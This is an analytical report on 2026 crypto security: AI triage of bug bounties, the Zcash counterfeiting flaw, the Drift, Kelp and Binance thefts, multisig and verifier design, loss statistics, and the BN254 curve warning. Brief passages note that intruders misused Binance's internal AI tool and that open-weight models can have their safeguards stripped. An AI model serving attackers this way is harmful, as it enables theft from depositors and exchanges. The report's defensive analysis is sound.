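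HackenProof says AI now sorts 70% of its reports with no human involved, and it wants to reach 85% by the end of 2026. At 6,100 reports a month, the current share leaves about 1,830 for people to read, fewer than the roughly 2,500 that arrived in December. At 85%, the total could double without giving staff more to read. But the 70% figure doesn't measure how accurately AI sorts the reports. If one in a thousand of the roughly 4,270 reports AI handles alone each month described a critical flaw that it wrongly dismissed, the platform would miss about four such flaws a month, and the researchers who reported them would still know how to exploit them.

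Since October, the developers of Firedancer, software for running the Solana network, have required researchers to burn, or permanently destroy, one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. One SOL was worth about $83 at the prices Drift used to value its April losses. At that price, submitting a thousand AI-written guesses would cost $83,000, while a researcher seeking a $5,000 reward would break even with a 1.7% chance of getting it. Because the SOL is destroyed, the developers gain nothing by rejecting a report.

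The fee is harder on researchers who find a real bug but report it after someone else. They still lose the fee, and duplicates are likely when many people run the same models on the same code. The general bounty platform HackerOne instead makes researchers verify their identities before they submit anything. That will put off some honest people too, especially in crypto, where many researchers use pseudonyms. HackerOne also lets customers limit how many reports their public programs receive, which helps the customer's staff more than it helps secure the code.

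### The Ethereum Foundation's larger security team

The Ethereum Foundation, facing the same glut, said in November that it had doubled the size of its protocol security team, The Block reported. It called AI a "more urgent risk" than quantum computing because models were increasingly finding flaws in working software faster than people could review them.

A powerful enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that protect Ethereum accounts. The Ethereum Foundation has set a 2029 deadline for moving to hash-based cryptography, which should resist such a machine. AI competes with that danger for attention but also adds to it, because models have begun to improve on decades-old algorithms and might weaken the mathematics behind today's signatures. Ethlabs, a nonprofit founded by former Foundation researchers, wants to bring the deadline forward to 2027. That would shorten the period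 of risk but give the security team a large amount of new code to check in less time.

Ethereum needs people to write repairs as well as reviewers. At about the same time, Protocol Guild, which funds developers of Ethereum's core software, reported that its membership had fallen by 9.5% to 172. Its organizer warned that a shortage of money could slow upgrades and force some development teams to close. The Foundation's expansion also does not directly help a badly configured application.

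### The Zcash flaw

A defender using AI found a serious flaw in Zcash before any known thief did. Zcash, a cryptocurrency rather than a DeFi protocol, lets people make payments without revealing the amounts. Its newest private pool, Orchard, relies on zero-knowledge proofs to enforce the rules, and a set of equations called a circuit defines what each proof must show. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that one part of Orchard's circuit had too few constraints. A user could feed false values into a multiplication, still pass the check, and so create unlimited counterfeit coins that nobody could detect.

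The flaw had been there since May 2022, in the sort of code that Stefanos Chaliasos had described as accidentally sheltered by its difficulty. Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for such problems. He found the flaw on 29 May, one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, and used the model to write a complete exploit that worked on a private test network. Developers had fixed the flaw by early June.

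Because Orchard hides amounts, cryptography alone can't show whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, partly because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it for years. That suggests the flaw was hard to find, but a successful counterfeiter would have had good reason to keep quiet. Wilcox and colleagues also say that Hornby had AI tools available only to legitimate researchers, as well as software he had built himself. Both would have given him a lead over attackers, though perhaps a short one.

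The price of Zcash fell by more than 30% after the disclosure, according to the OECD's *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Market Turmoil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the same incident monitor that had overstated AI's part in DeFi's losses. There was no evidence of a theft, and part of the fall presumably reflected expectations about the future. One reader of the disclosure asked what would happen if a North Korean hacker with a stronger model found the next flaw first. A loss of this size also gives other teams a reason to repair flaws quietly. Wilcox and colleagues deserve some credit for stating what they could not rule out, since that can't have helped the price.

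Shielded Labs proposed an upgrade that would let anyone check the supply. Users would move their coins from Orchard to a new pool through a turnstile, a rule that lets out no more coins than went in. If 100 genuine coins had entered Orchard and a thief had made 20 more, the turnstile would let out only 100. This would prevent counterfeits from increasing the total supply, but a thief who moved early could get all 20 out, leaving honest owners unable to move 20 of theirs. Shielded Labs also started a project to formally verify the circuit, a method well suited to catching a fault like this one, where an equation lacked a constraint.

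### Devices and signatures

The April thieves deceived people, which better code would not have prevented. In the Bloomberg article carried by the Miami Herald, Aneirin Flynn of Failsafe said several clients were installing software that continuously scans laptops, phones and other devices on a network and alerts managers to suspicious activity. Drift suspects that malware reached its contributors' devices, the kind of equipment this software monitors. But similar software at LayerZero had missed the thieves' malware.

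Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, compares the theft to schemes in which North Koreans get remote jobs under false identities. It recommends treating hiring, access rights and high-risk approvals as core parts of security. That advice is more useful than another scanner if it leads a team to assume that somebody's laptop is already infected and ensure it can't authorize anything important.

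In its relaunch plan, Drift promised to require signers to use devices reserved for signing, which would make a fake wallet app on a signer's everyday phone much less dangerous. Signers would also have to check the content of each transaction outside their usual signing program. This check is meant to catch disguised transactions like those that fooled two council members.

LayerZero adopted a related safeguard, a tool called OneSig that lets signers download a transaction and calculate its digital fingerprint on their own computers before approving it. This prevents a compromised server from substituting a different transaction, as happened to Bybit's staff in 2025. The fingerprint confirms which transaction someone is signing but not that they understand it, so it would have helped less at Drift.

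Rules about devices also work only if people follow them. In May, LayerZero admitted that one of its signers had used a company signing device for a personal trade about three and a half years earlier, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). The company removed the signer and has since installed software on its signing devices to detect unusual activity.

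Requiring more signatures makes deception harder. LayerZero planned to move from three of five signers to seven of ten. Raydium, a trading protocol on Solana, requires three of four, all using devices that never connect to a network. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of deceiving any one signer, and that success with one doesn't affect the others. The chance of deceiving enough of them is then:

| Signatures required | Chance of success |
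|---|---|
| 2 of 5, as at Drift in April | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5, as at LayerZero before the change | 0.86% |
| 3 of 4, as at Raydium | 0.37% |
| 7 of 10, as LayerZero planned | 0.0009% |

Drift's arrangement was about nine times weaker than one that required a single extra signature. The last row is too optimistic, because signers are rarely independent. They know one another, attend the same conferences and may all read the same false screen, in which case a thief who controls it needs to succeed only once, however many signers there are.

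Time limits would also have hindered the Drift thieves, who needed durable nonces to keep their signed transactions valid. Drift said it would disable durable nonces for all its signers, and Raydium makes each transaction expire after a fixed period.

In November, Solana's developers considered removing durable nonces from the whole network in 2027, according to Brooks (2026) in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*. Without them, a Solana transaction expires after about 90 seconds, according to Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*, and carrying one to a disconnected device and back can easily take longer. Exchanges and custodians would therefore have to rethink how they sign offline. If some of them responded by keeping their keys online, the change would prevent thefts that rely on durable nonces but make it easier to steal keys.

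### What Drift had changed by the autumn

Mike Blank, chief product officer of the blockchain company R3, told Ng that the difference between protocols would be whether a thief with one stolen key could empty them or only halt them. In April, deceiving two signers was enough to empty Drift. By October, according to Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing*, the exchange ran from a new address on Solana with new keys and had divided administrators' powers among cold, warm and hot keys. A timelock delayed changes made with the warm keys. The team had also dropped two products, which left less code to defend.

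The timelock is probably the most valuable of these changes. Range says the kind of delay that Drift removed in March typically lasts 24 to 72 hours, far longer than Drift needed to pause the exchange in April. A delay helps only if someone notices the waiting transaction, so Drift's plan paired it with real-time alerts. The plan promised timelocks on all critical administrative actions, but the filing mentions one only for the warm keys. If the cold keys can make major changes immediately, customers depend on how well the holders guard those keys.

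Drift also promised to bring in outside signers from other Solana organizations and to share signers' identities only with people who need to know them. Secrecy would make it harder to repeat a plot in which impostors spent six months befriending the people they needed, but it also keeps customers from easily judging whether the signers are competent or independent of one another.

Velocity's bluntest precaution was to stop accepting deposits and new accounts after the Binance theft in late October, so that stolen assets could not enter the exchange. Deposits were still closed when trading resumed on 26 November. Closing deposits keeps out stolen collateral, but an exchange can't keep them closed for long if it plans to repay its victims from trading revenue.

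### More than one verifier

LayerZero took three weeks to accept part of the blame for the Kelp theft, saying on 8 May that it had "made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. Two days earlier, Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* had reported Kelp's claim that the two companies reviewed the arrangement in eight meetings over about two and a half years.

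LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone. The company also said it would change its default settings to require five verifiers where possible and never fewer than three. Ten days later, The Defiant described the new default as three out of three. These changes would have stopped the theft in the form it took, but they don't rule out similar thefts. The contracts still enforce whatever settings an application's developers choose, as LayerZero (2026) acknowledged, so developers can still rely on a single verifier run by another company.

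If a thief has a 1% chance of deceiving each of three independent verifiers, the chance of deceiving all three is one in a million. But if all three must sign and each is offline 1% of the time, the bridge will be unavailable about 3% of the time, which most users would gladly accept. The greater danger is that seemingly separate verifiers may get their information from the same servers.

OpenZeppelin repeats the Security Alliance's advice to compare answers from several independent sources and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. This would have exposed LayerZero's altered servers, but the thieves knocked out the verifier's outside provider, and the verifier kept signing without it. A safer verifier would stop signing when it lost a source. An attacker could then halt the bridge by flooding a provider with traffic, but a delayed transfer is much better than a forged one. LayerZero has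 since given itself finer control over how many sources must agree, and it is writing a second version of the verifier's software so that one flaw is less likely to affect every copy.

The company also replaced the servers that the thieves had entered instead of cleaning them. Administrators now get privileged access only when they need it, with credentials that expire quickly, and the system checks both the device and the login session on every administrative request. These checks address the intruders' method of getting in, which was to use stolen sessions.

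Kelp moved its bridge from LayerZero to a competitor, Chainlink, and Solv Protocol said it would do the same for more than $700 million in tokenized bitcoin. Switching providers punishes LayerZero, but it makes depositors safer only if the new bridge has no single point of failure of its own.

### Cybersecurity in Aave's collateral rules

Aave could have lent less against rsETH, even though it could not have repaired Kelp's bridge. In May Linda Jeng, Aave's chief legal and policy officer, said the lender was expanding its risk framework for collateral to include cybersecurity. Lenders have usually looked at how far an asset's price might fall and how easily they could sell it, but those checks are little help in judging whether someone can release 116,500 tokens with one forged message.

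The plan Jeng described, as Bloomberg reported it, had no published criteria, so its value depends on how Aave uses the information. A lender could refuse an asset whose bridge relied on one verifier, or accept only a small amount of it. The Kelp thieves borrowed about 87% of the value of the rsETH they deposited. If Aave had capped further rsETH deposits at $50 million, they could have borrowed about $44 million there instead of $193 million. Kelp would have lost just as much, but Aave might not have needed a rescue. The cap would also have limited how much honest rsETH holders could borrow.

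A lender can easily check some of the relevant facts, such as how many verifiers a bridge requires and whether an issuer's administrators face a timelock, but it cannot check others. In April, Aave could have read Kelp's verifier setting on the blockchain, but it could not have seen that intruders were inside LayerZero's servers. Settings can also change after a lender approves an asset. If Aave had rated Kelp's bridge when it still required two verifiers, the rating would have been fair at the time but out of date by April.

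## June to December 2026: what the record of losses showed

In June, Mitchell Amador, who runs the bug bounty company Immunefi, spoke of a "vulnerability apocalypse". A month later Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called the feared wave of AI hacks a "false alarm", citing lower monthly losses and a fall in the median theft. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken replied that the wave could still come even if such hacks were "not dominant yet".

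Amador's phrase is about flaws, and he has a good case, since Immunefi confirmed about four times as many critical flaws in October as a year earlier. Qureshi was talking about stolen money. Both could be right if defenders found most of the flaws first, or if the flaws that thieves found were worth little. All three men had a stake in the answer, because Immunefi and Hacken sell protection against hacks and Dragonfly's investments suffer if depositors leave DeFi.

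Neither of Qureshi's measures is a good way to detect the change people had feared. Almost any month looked calm after April. The median can be even more misleading. Suppose thieves rob nine protocols in a typical month, with a median theft of $1 million. AI then lets newcomers take $20,000 each from ten neglected contracts, while the original nine thefts go ahead as before. The month now has nineteen thefts, and the median falls to $20,000. Many small thefts of this kind would follow from the cost argument made in the spring, so its supporters should have expected the median to fall.

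But the ten extra thefts in this example totaled only $200,000. If the thefts AI adds are this small, Qureshi is right about the risk to someone with savings in a large lender, even though the number of thefts has doubled.

### Claude Fable 5 as a test

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June was a rough test of the pessimists' forecast. Much of the worry in April and May had been about what would happen once the public could use a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was such a model, although its filters passed hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

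CertiK's figures show no obvious jump in exploits after the release. The firm attributed 204 incidents to code flaws in the first half of 2026, an average of 34 a month. In November, the fifth full month after the release, it listed 34 incidents as exploits. The two categories may not match exactly, since CertiK has classified thefts inconsistently before, and one month is a small sample. Still, a large wave of exploits should have shown up in these figures.

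A flat count has at least three possible explanations. The filters may have worked. Thieves may already have had nearly as much help from older models, in which case the wave of hacks came in the first half of the year. Or attackers and defenders may have got better at finding flaws at about the same rate. The rise in confirmed bug reports fits the third explanation best but doesn't rule out the other two.

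Ajayi's reply is hard to test, because one quiet month can't refute a claim that something is still coming, but he has one good reason for it. Filters apply only to models that a company runs on its own computers, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, estimated in December that open-weight models trail unreleased frontier models by months, according to The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026). He was writing about attacks on cryptography, but the same delay should apply to attacks on contracts. If Drake is right, Fable 5's filters gave defenders little more than some extra time.

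### Old and unpublished contracts

The best evidence of a change is the age of the contracts thieves attacked. CertiK counted 73 contracts at least a year old that were exploited in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the rate more than tripled. If each was a separate incident, old contracts accounted for over a third of the code exploits in that half-year.

The cost argument predicts this pattern. Growth in the number of old contracts can't explain much of it. Most of the code from DeFi's 2020 to 2022 boom was more than a year old long before 2025, and the number of old contracts did not triple in a year.

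Copied code is a better rival explanation. Developers reuse one another's code, so a thief who finds a flaw in one old contract can often use it against several others, and the 73 exploited contracts may represent far fewer discoveries. Developers may also have made new contracts safer, perhaps by checking them with AI before launch, which would push thieves toward older ones. The count also isn't a fully independent test of the argument, because it includes January's thefts, such as the one from Truebit, which were part of the reason specialists started making it.

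Chainalysis put the amount taken from unverified contracts, where AI could plausibly make the most difference, at $36.7 million. A single theft can make up most of a total this small. Truebit's contract, whose source code was private, lost about $26 million, which would be 71% of that total. Drift lost about eight times the full $36.7 million in twelve minutes.

Neither firm's figure shows how thieves found the flaws. The theory that AI made neglected code worth searching fits both figures better than any other single explanation, but a few industrious people with ordinary tools could account for a good part of both.

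### Keys, signers and infrastructure

Hacken estimated that 88% of second-quarter losses came from compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. That estimate supports the people who told Manuel Aráoz in May that code was not DeFi's main problem.

The second quarter began with the Drift and Kelp thefts, though, which together took about $577 million. If the quarter's losses came to $750 million, which is plausible because losses in April and most of May were nearly $700 million, Hacken's 88% would be $660 million. Without the two large thefts, operational failures would account for $83 million of the remaining $173 million, or slightly less than half. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to what the next victim should worry about, although it fairly describes where the money went.

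Across the crypto industry, losses to hacks in 2026 were on course to be high but not unprecedented, and not much better than in 2025. The National cites estimates of between $2.35 billion and $2.68 billion up to late October. At that pace the year would have ended at around $3 billion, somewhat below the $3.4 billion that Chainalysis counted for 2025. Without the Bybit hack in 2025 and the Drift and Kelp hacks in 2026, losses in 2026 were running 10% to 30% ahead. Different firms counted the two years, so a gap of that size could be mostly due to differences in method.

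### The Binance theft of 29 October

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than twice as much as all the year's earlier hacks combined. The company's preliminary report of 3 November, as summarized by Fakti.bg, describes months of preparation. In June an employee downloaded a tampered installer for a common developer program. Binance's security systems detected suspicious activity, but by then the intruders had learned which employees were responsible for the wallets. In September they lured a developer into a fake job interview and got him to download a test project containing malware, which the security software missed. In October they gained access to the devices of two more engineers and got the permissions they needed to plant software inside the exchange's systems.

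On 29 October the thieves used an internal service that signs the exchange's transactions. In four minutes they moved 233 million XRP, a widely traded cryptocurrency, out of five wallets. They also took about 18,270 bitcoin and, in a single transaction, 167,464 ether and 63 other tokens. After Binance halted withdrawals, a feature of Ethereum let the thieves keep moving funds. The company found no evidence that anyone had stolen a wallet's private key. As at Drift, the thieves had used genuine signatures.

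On 31 October, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hacking activity it calls TraderTraitor. TRM Labs also attributed it to North Korea, with high confidence. North Korea denied it. The use of fake job interviews and infected code supports the attribution, since both are among North Korea's usual ways of breaking into crypto companies.

Binance recovered far more than DeFi's victims did. By its preliminary count, it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, compared with about 3% at Drift. Much of the difference comes from the kind of assets involved. Sergej Kunz of 1inch said the stablecoin companies Tether and Circle froze more than $2.4 billion of their own tokens, whereas nobody can freeze ether. Fakti.bg also reports that Binance had recovered 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. Less than half of the stolen coins had been frozen,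 so the company had presumably refilled its wallets from its own funds.

### What the theft meant for the argument about DeFi

Binance is a company, not a DeFi protocol. Its customers hand over their coins and trust its staff and servers to return them. No smart contract failed, so the theft is not evidence that contract code is safe or unsafe.

The Binance loss distorted the statistics people used to argue about code, as the Bybit theft had in 2025. CertiK found that code flaws caused 12% of losses in the first half of the year. If that share held until the Binance loss, including Binance cuts it to about 3.4%, even though the number of exploited contracts is the same. The number of code exploits and the dollars lost to them are a better guide than their share of the total to whether AI is making code more dangerous.

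The Binance theft has more bearing on whether DeFi was prepared. Binance lost about eleven times as much as Drift and Kelp combined, even though it was a large company and its software caught the first intrusion. Many people had thought in the spring that small teams with thin security budgets were easy targets and that bigger, better-funded companies would cope. A DeFi team of twenty people can't expect to stop the same attackers by outspending them, so it is better off making sure that no employee's computer can release much money.

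Experts quoted in Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) mostly agreed that the failure was operational. Carsten Menke of the Swiss bank Julius Baer called it "not a crypto issue, but a company issue" and recommended that people hold their own coins in offline storage. Georgy Kucherin of the security firm Kaspersky cited a separate incident at the prediction platform Polymarket, involving a supplier's compromised script, as a sign that exchanges are exposed through suppliers as well as staff. Sandeep Pyapali, founder of the payments company Mesta, expected exchanges to need tougher circuit breakers, deeper insurance and larger reserves.

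Pyapali's list is sensible, but a circuit breaker would have to be out of the thieves' reach. He also suggested that Binance's systems may have classified the withdrawals as legitimate. If so, a limit enforced by the same systems would have been no more useful than Drift's limits were after its administrators were deceived.

### AI's part in the Binance theft

Menke also said there was no evidence that AI had played a role. That was reasonable on 31 October but out of date three days later. According to Binance's preliminary report, the intruders misused one of the company's internal AI tools on their way to the systems that manage its wallets.

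This is firmer evidence than anyone produced for Drift or Kelp, where investigators inferred the use of AI from the style of the attack. Here the victim reported findings from its own records, although doing so hurt its reputation somewhat. The findings are still preliminary, and they don't establish how much the tool mattered. The intruders already controlled an employee's computer and had spent months learning who did what, so they might have succeeded without the tool, though more slowly.

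At Binance the AI belonged to the victim, which was not the kind of AI use people had argued about in the spring. Nick Carlsen had suspected that North Korea used AI to design its attacks, and Aráoz had feared agents that find flaws in code. None of the published smart-contract tests measured the risk seen at Binance, because they had agents attack a contract rather than move through a company's systems. The remedy is also different. A company can treat an internal AI tool like a new employee with wide access, and restrict what it can reach and what it can do without a person's approval.

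Many DeFi teams use AI tools to write and check their code, and the bug reports of 2026 give them good reason to use more. The Binance theft is more a reason to be careful about which systems those tools can access than a reason to stop using them.

### October and November

The trackers' totals for October are almost useless for measuring DeFi losses because the Binance theft dominates them. PeckShield counted $6.48 billion in 56 hacks, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November*. Subtracting a rounded $6.3 billion for Binance leaves about $180 million for everyone else. Subtracting $6.34 billion, the figure the company later used, leaves only $140 million, more than a fifth less.

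November is more informative. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, gives CertiK's breakdown of the month's 63 incidents, from which the last row and the averages follow:

| Cause | Incidents | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet compromise | 11 | $207.6 million | $18.9 million |
| Private key compromise | 6 | $22.1 million | $3.7 million |
| Exploit | 34 | $21.5 million | $0.6 million |
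| Everything else | 12 | $17.0 million | $1.4 million |

The average wallet compromise cost about thirty times as much as the average exploit. But the largest incident on CertiK's list was a $133 million loss at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French bank. Attackers got in through an outside provider's platform and transferred money from the bank's own account. Some of it may later have been converted into crypto. CertiK must have counted this as a wallet compromise, because no other category's losses total that much. The second-largest incident, a theft of about $49 million from the Brazilian exchange Mercado Bitcoin, must be in the same category if CertiK's valuation was close to PeckShield's.

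Without the bank and the exchange, the nine remaining wallet compromises had an average loss of about $2.8 million, between four and five times that of the average exploit. For DeFi, stolen access still cost more per incident than exploits did, but by a much smaller margin than the headline figure of thirty times.

DeFi losses for the month were at most about $87 million. Both firms counted about $268 million in total losses, and this is what remains after subtracting those of Arkéa and Mercado Bitcoin. The actual amount is lower if any of the other victims were exchanges or private individuals. In April, DeFi projects lost $609.3 million by CertiK's count.

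Code exploits did even less damage. Thieves used them to take $21.5 million in November 2026, about a sixth of what Balancer lost to a single rounding flaw a year earlier. Measured by money lost, Qureshi's forecast held up well for at least four months after he made it, though one more flaw like Balancer's would make November's low total look like luck.

CertiK and PeckShield differ on whether hacks were becoming more frequent. CertiK recorded 34.4% fewer incidents than in October, which implies a fall from about 96 to 63, while PeckShield recorded a rise from 56 to 64. PeckShield lists only what it considers major hacks, so small incidents may have become rarer while larger ones became slightly more common. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could be chance. Coin Insider concludes from PeckShield's count that the number of major incidents continued to rise, but an increase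 of eight hacks is weak evidence for that.

Coin Insider also says that November's losses were considerably higher than October's when the Binance theft is excluded. That comparison leaves out October's largest theft but includes November's, the Arkéa theft. Without Arkéa, November's losses drop to about $136 million, no higher than October's without Binance.

### The warning about Tornado Cash

In the year's last warning, on 6 December, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. The service's zero-knowledge proofs depend on an elliptic curve called BN254. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes their post as saying that the curve "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers without a quantum computer.

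Elliptic curves are useful because a computer can calculate the point *kG* almost instantly from a starting point *G* and a secret number *k*, but recovering *k* from *kG* should take longer than anyone can wait. On a typical curve whose numbers are *n* bits long, the best general method needs about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is 2^128 for the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures.

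Drake wrote on 3 December that AI had found a faster method. Its running time was not public, and he marked his account as a speculative best guess. One possibility he gave was 2^(*n*/3) steps, which for a 256-bit curve is about 2^85, or several trillion times less work than before. Such an attack would still be very expensive, so he expected attackers to go after the largest targets first. He thought BN254 was more exposed than the signature curve because it has an additional structure, called a pairing. The pairing makes proofs quick to check, but it also gives an attacker more structure to exploit.

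Others had given reasons to take him seriously. On 2 December three US government bodies urged organizations to speed up their move to new cryptography. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, according to The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026). The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and the government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

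Those assurances can be consistent with the Foundation's advice. An attack that only a rich and determined group could afford is not a widespread threat, but it could still be worth paying for if one target held $444 million, roughly what Tornado Cash's four pools contained. Drake said such attacks were within reach of well-resourced adversaries. Nobody outside a small circle could check that claim while the method stayed secret, so depositors had to decide how far to trust him. Because withdrawing costs little, the advice is easy to defend even if he turns out to be too pessimistic.

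### How a forged proof would empty the pools

A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount of ether and keeps a secret note. To withdraw, the user submits a proof that they hold the note for one of the deposits, without revealing which. The contract checks the proof and pays. It keeps no list of who is owed what, because such a list would reveal which deposit each withdrawal came from.

The proofs can be trusted only if nobody knows certain secret numbers from the system's setup, which the participants were meant to destroy. Someone who could reverse the curve's calculation could recover those numbers from public data and write valid proofs for deposits nobody made. Drake warned that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash. Each withdrawal pays a fixed amount, so he presumably meant that anyone able to forge one proof could keep forging them until the pools were empty.

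No administrator can replace or repair the contracts, so in that respect they resemble the abandoned contracts that thieves had been searching all year. The cost argument, however, was about mistakes that developers had made and nobody had noticed. These contracts became less safe because someone, or some model, got better at mathematics, which can happen even if the code is perfect and an audit or formal proof of it still holds.

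Drake and Sanso told users to withdraw calmly, to a fresh address, and never to share their notes with anyone offering help. Staying calm is hard because, if a thief does forge proofs, the pools will pay whoever withdraws first and the last honest depositors will get nothing. Aave's depositors faced the same incentive in April and rushed to withdraw. About 5,150 ether left Tornado Cash in the first three hours. At that rate, the pools, which held about 306,000 ether, would be empty in a little over a week.

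The warning also applied to some of the year's thieves. The Drift thieves had sent ether through Tornado Cash in July, and any they had left in the pools was as exposed as everyone else's.

### Rollups, bridges and coins in storage

The Foundation said ordinary wallets and Ethereum's base layer needed no action. The more important part of the warning for DeFi concerned bridges and rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and report the results to Ethereum. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) notes that many of them use proofs based on the BN254 curve, partly because Ethereum has long had built-in support for it. The Foundation asked teams on every blockchain to review what else would protect their users if those proofs failed.

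After the Kelp theft, Katana chose to trust a bridge route that relied on proofs over one that relied on signatures. That was reasonable when the danger was a verifier acting on false information, but after December the route's safety also depended on which curve its proofs used. A bridge that requires both a proof and independent signatures would be safer than one that relies on either alone. A withdrawal limit would also help, whether a thief forged the proof or the signatures.

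It also strengthens the case for letting people intervene, despite Michael Egorov's objection that people are a weak point. Operators who can pause a rollup and replace its proof system can fix this problem, but nobody can do that for Tornado Cash.

Large bitcoin holders also took precautions. An attacker needs a public key to work out the private key, and a typical Bitcoin address hides its public key until the owner first spends from it. Binance began moving its offline reserves to addresses whose public keys had never appeared on the blockchain. River, a bitcoin financial services firm, did the same with about 32,231 bitcoin. Menke's October advice to keep coins in offline storage was still good, but it now mattered whether the owner had already spent from the address.

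According to The Block, Drake proposed in November a target of December 2028 for Ethereum's move to new cryptography, a year ahead of the Foundation's deadline. By 3 December, he wanted custodians to move their coins within eight to twelve weeks.

As of 6 December, nobody had reported an actual attack on BN254. Tornado Cash's users could withdraw most of the money before one came, but not the deposits whose owners had lost their notes. Only someone who could forge a proof could withdraw those.
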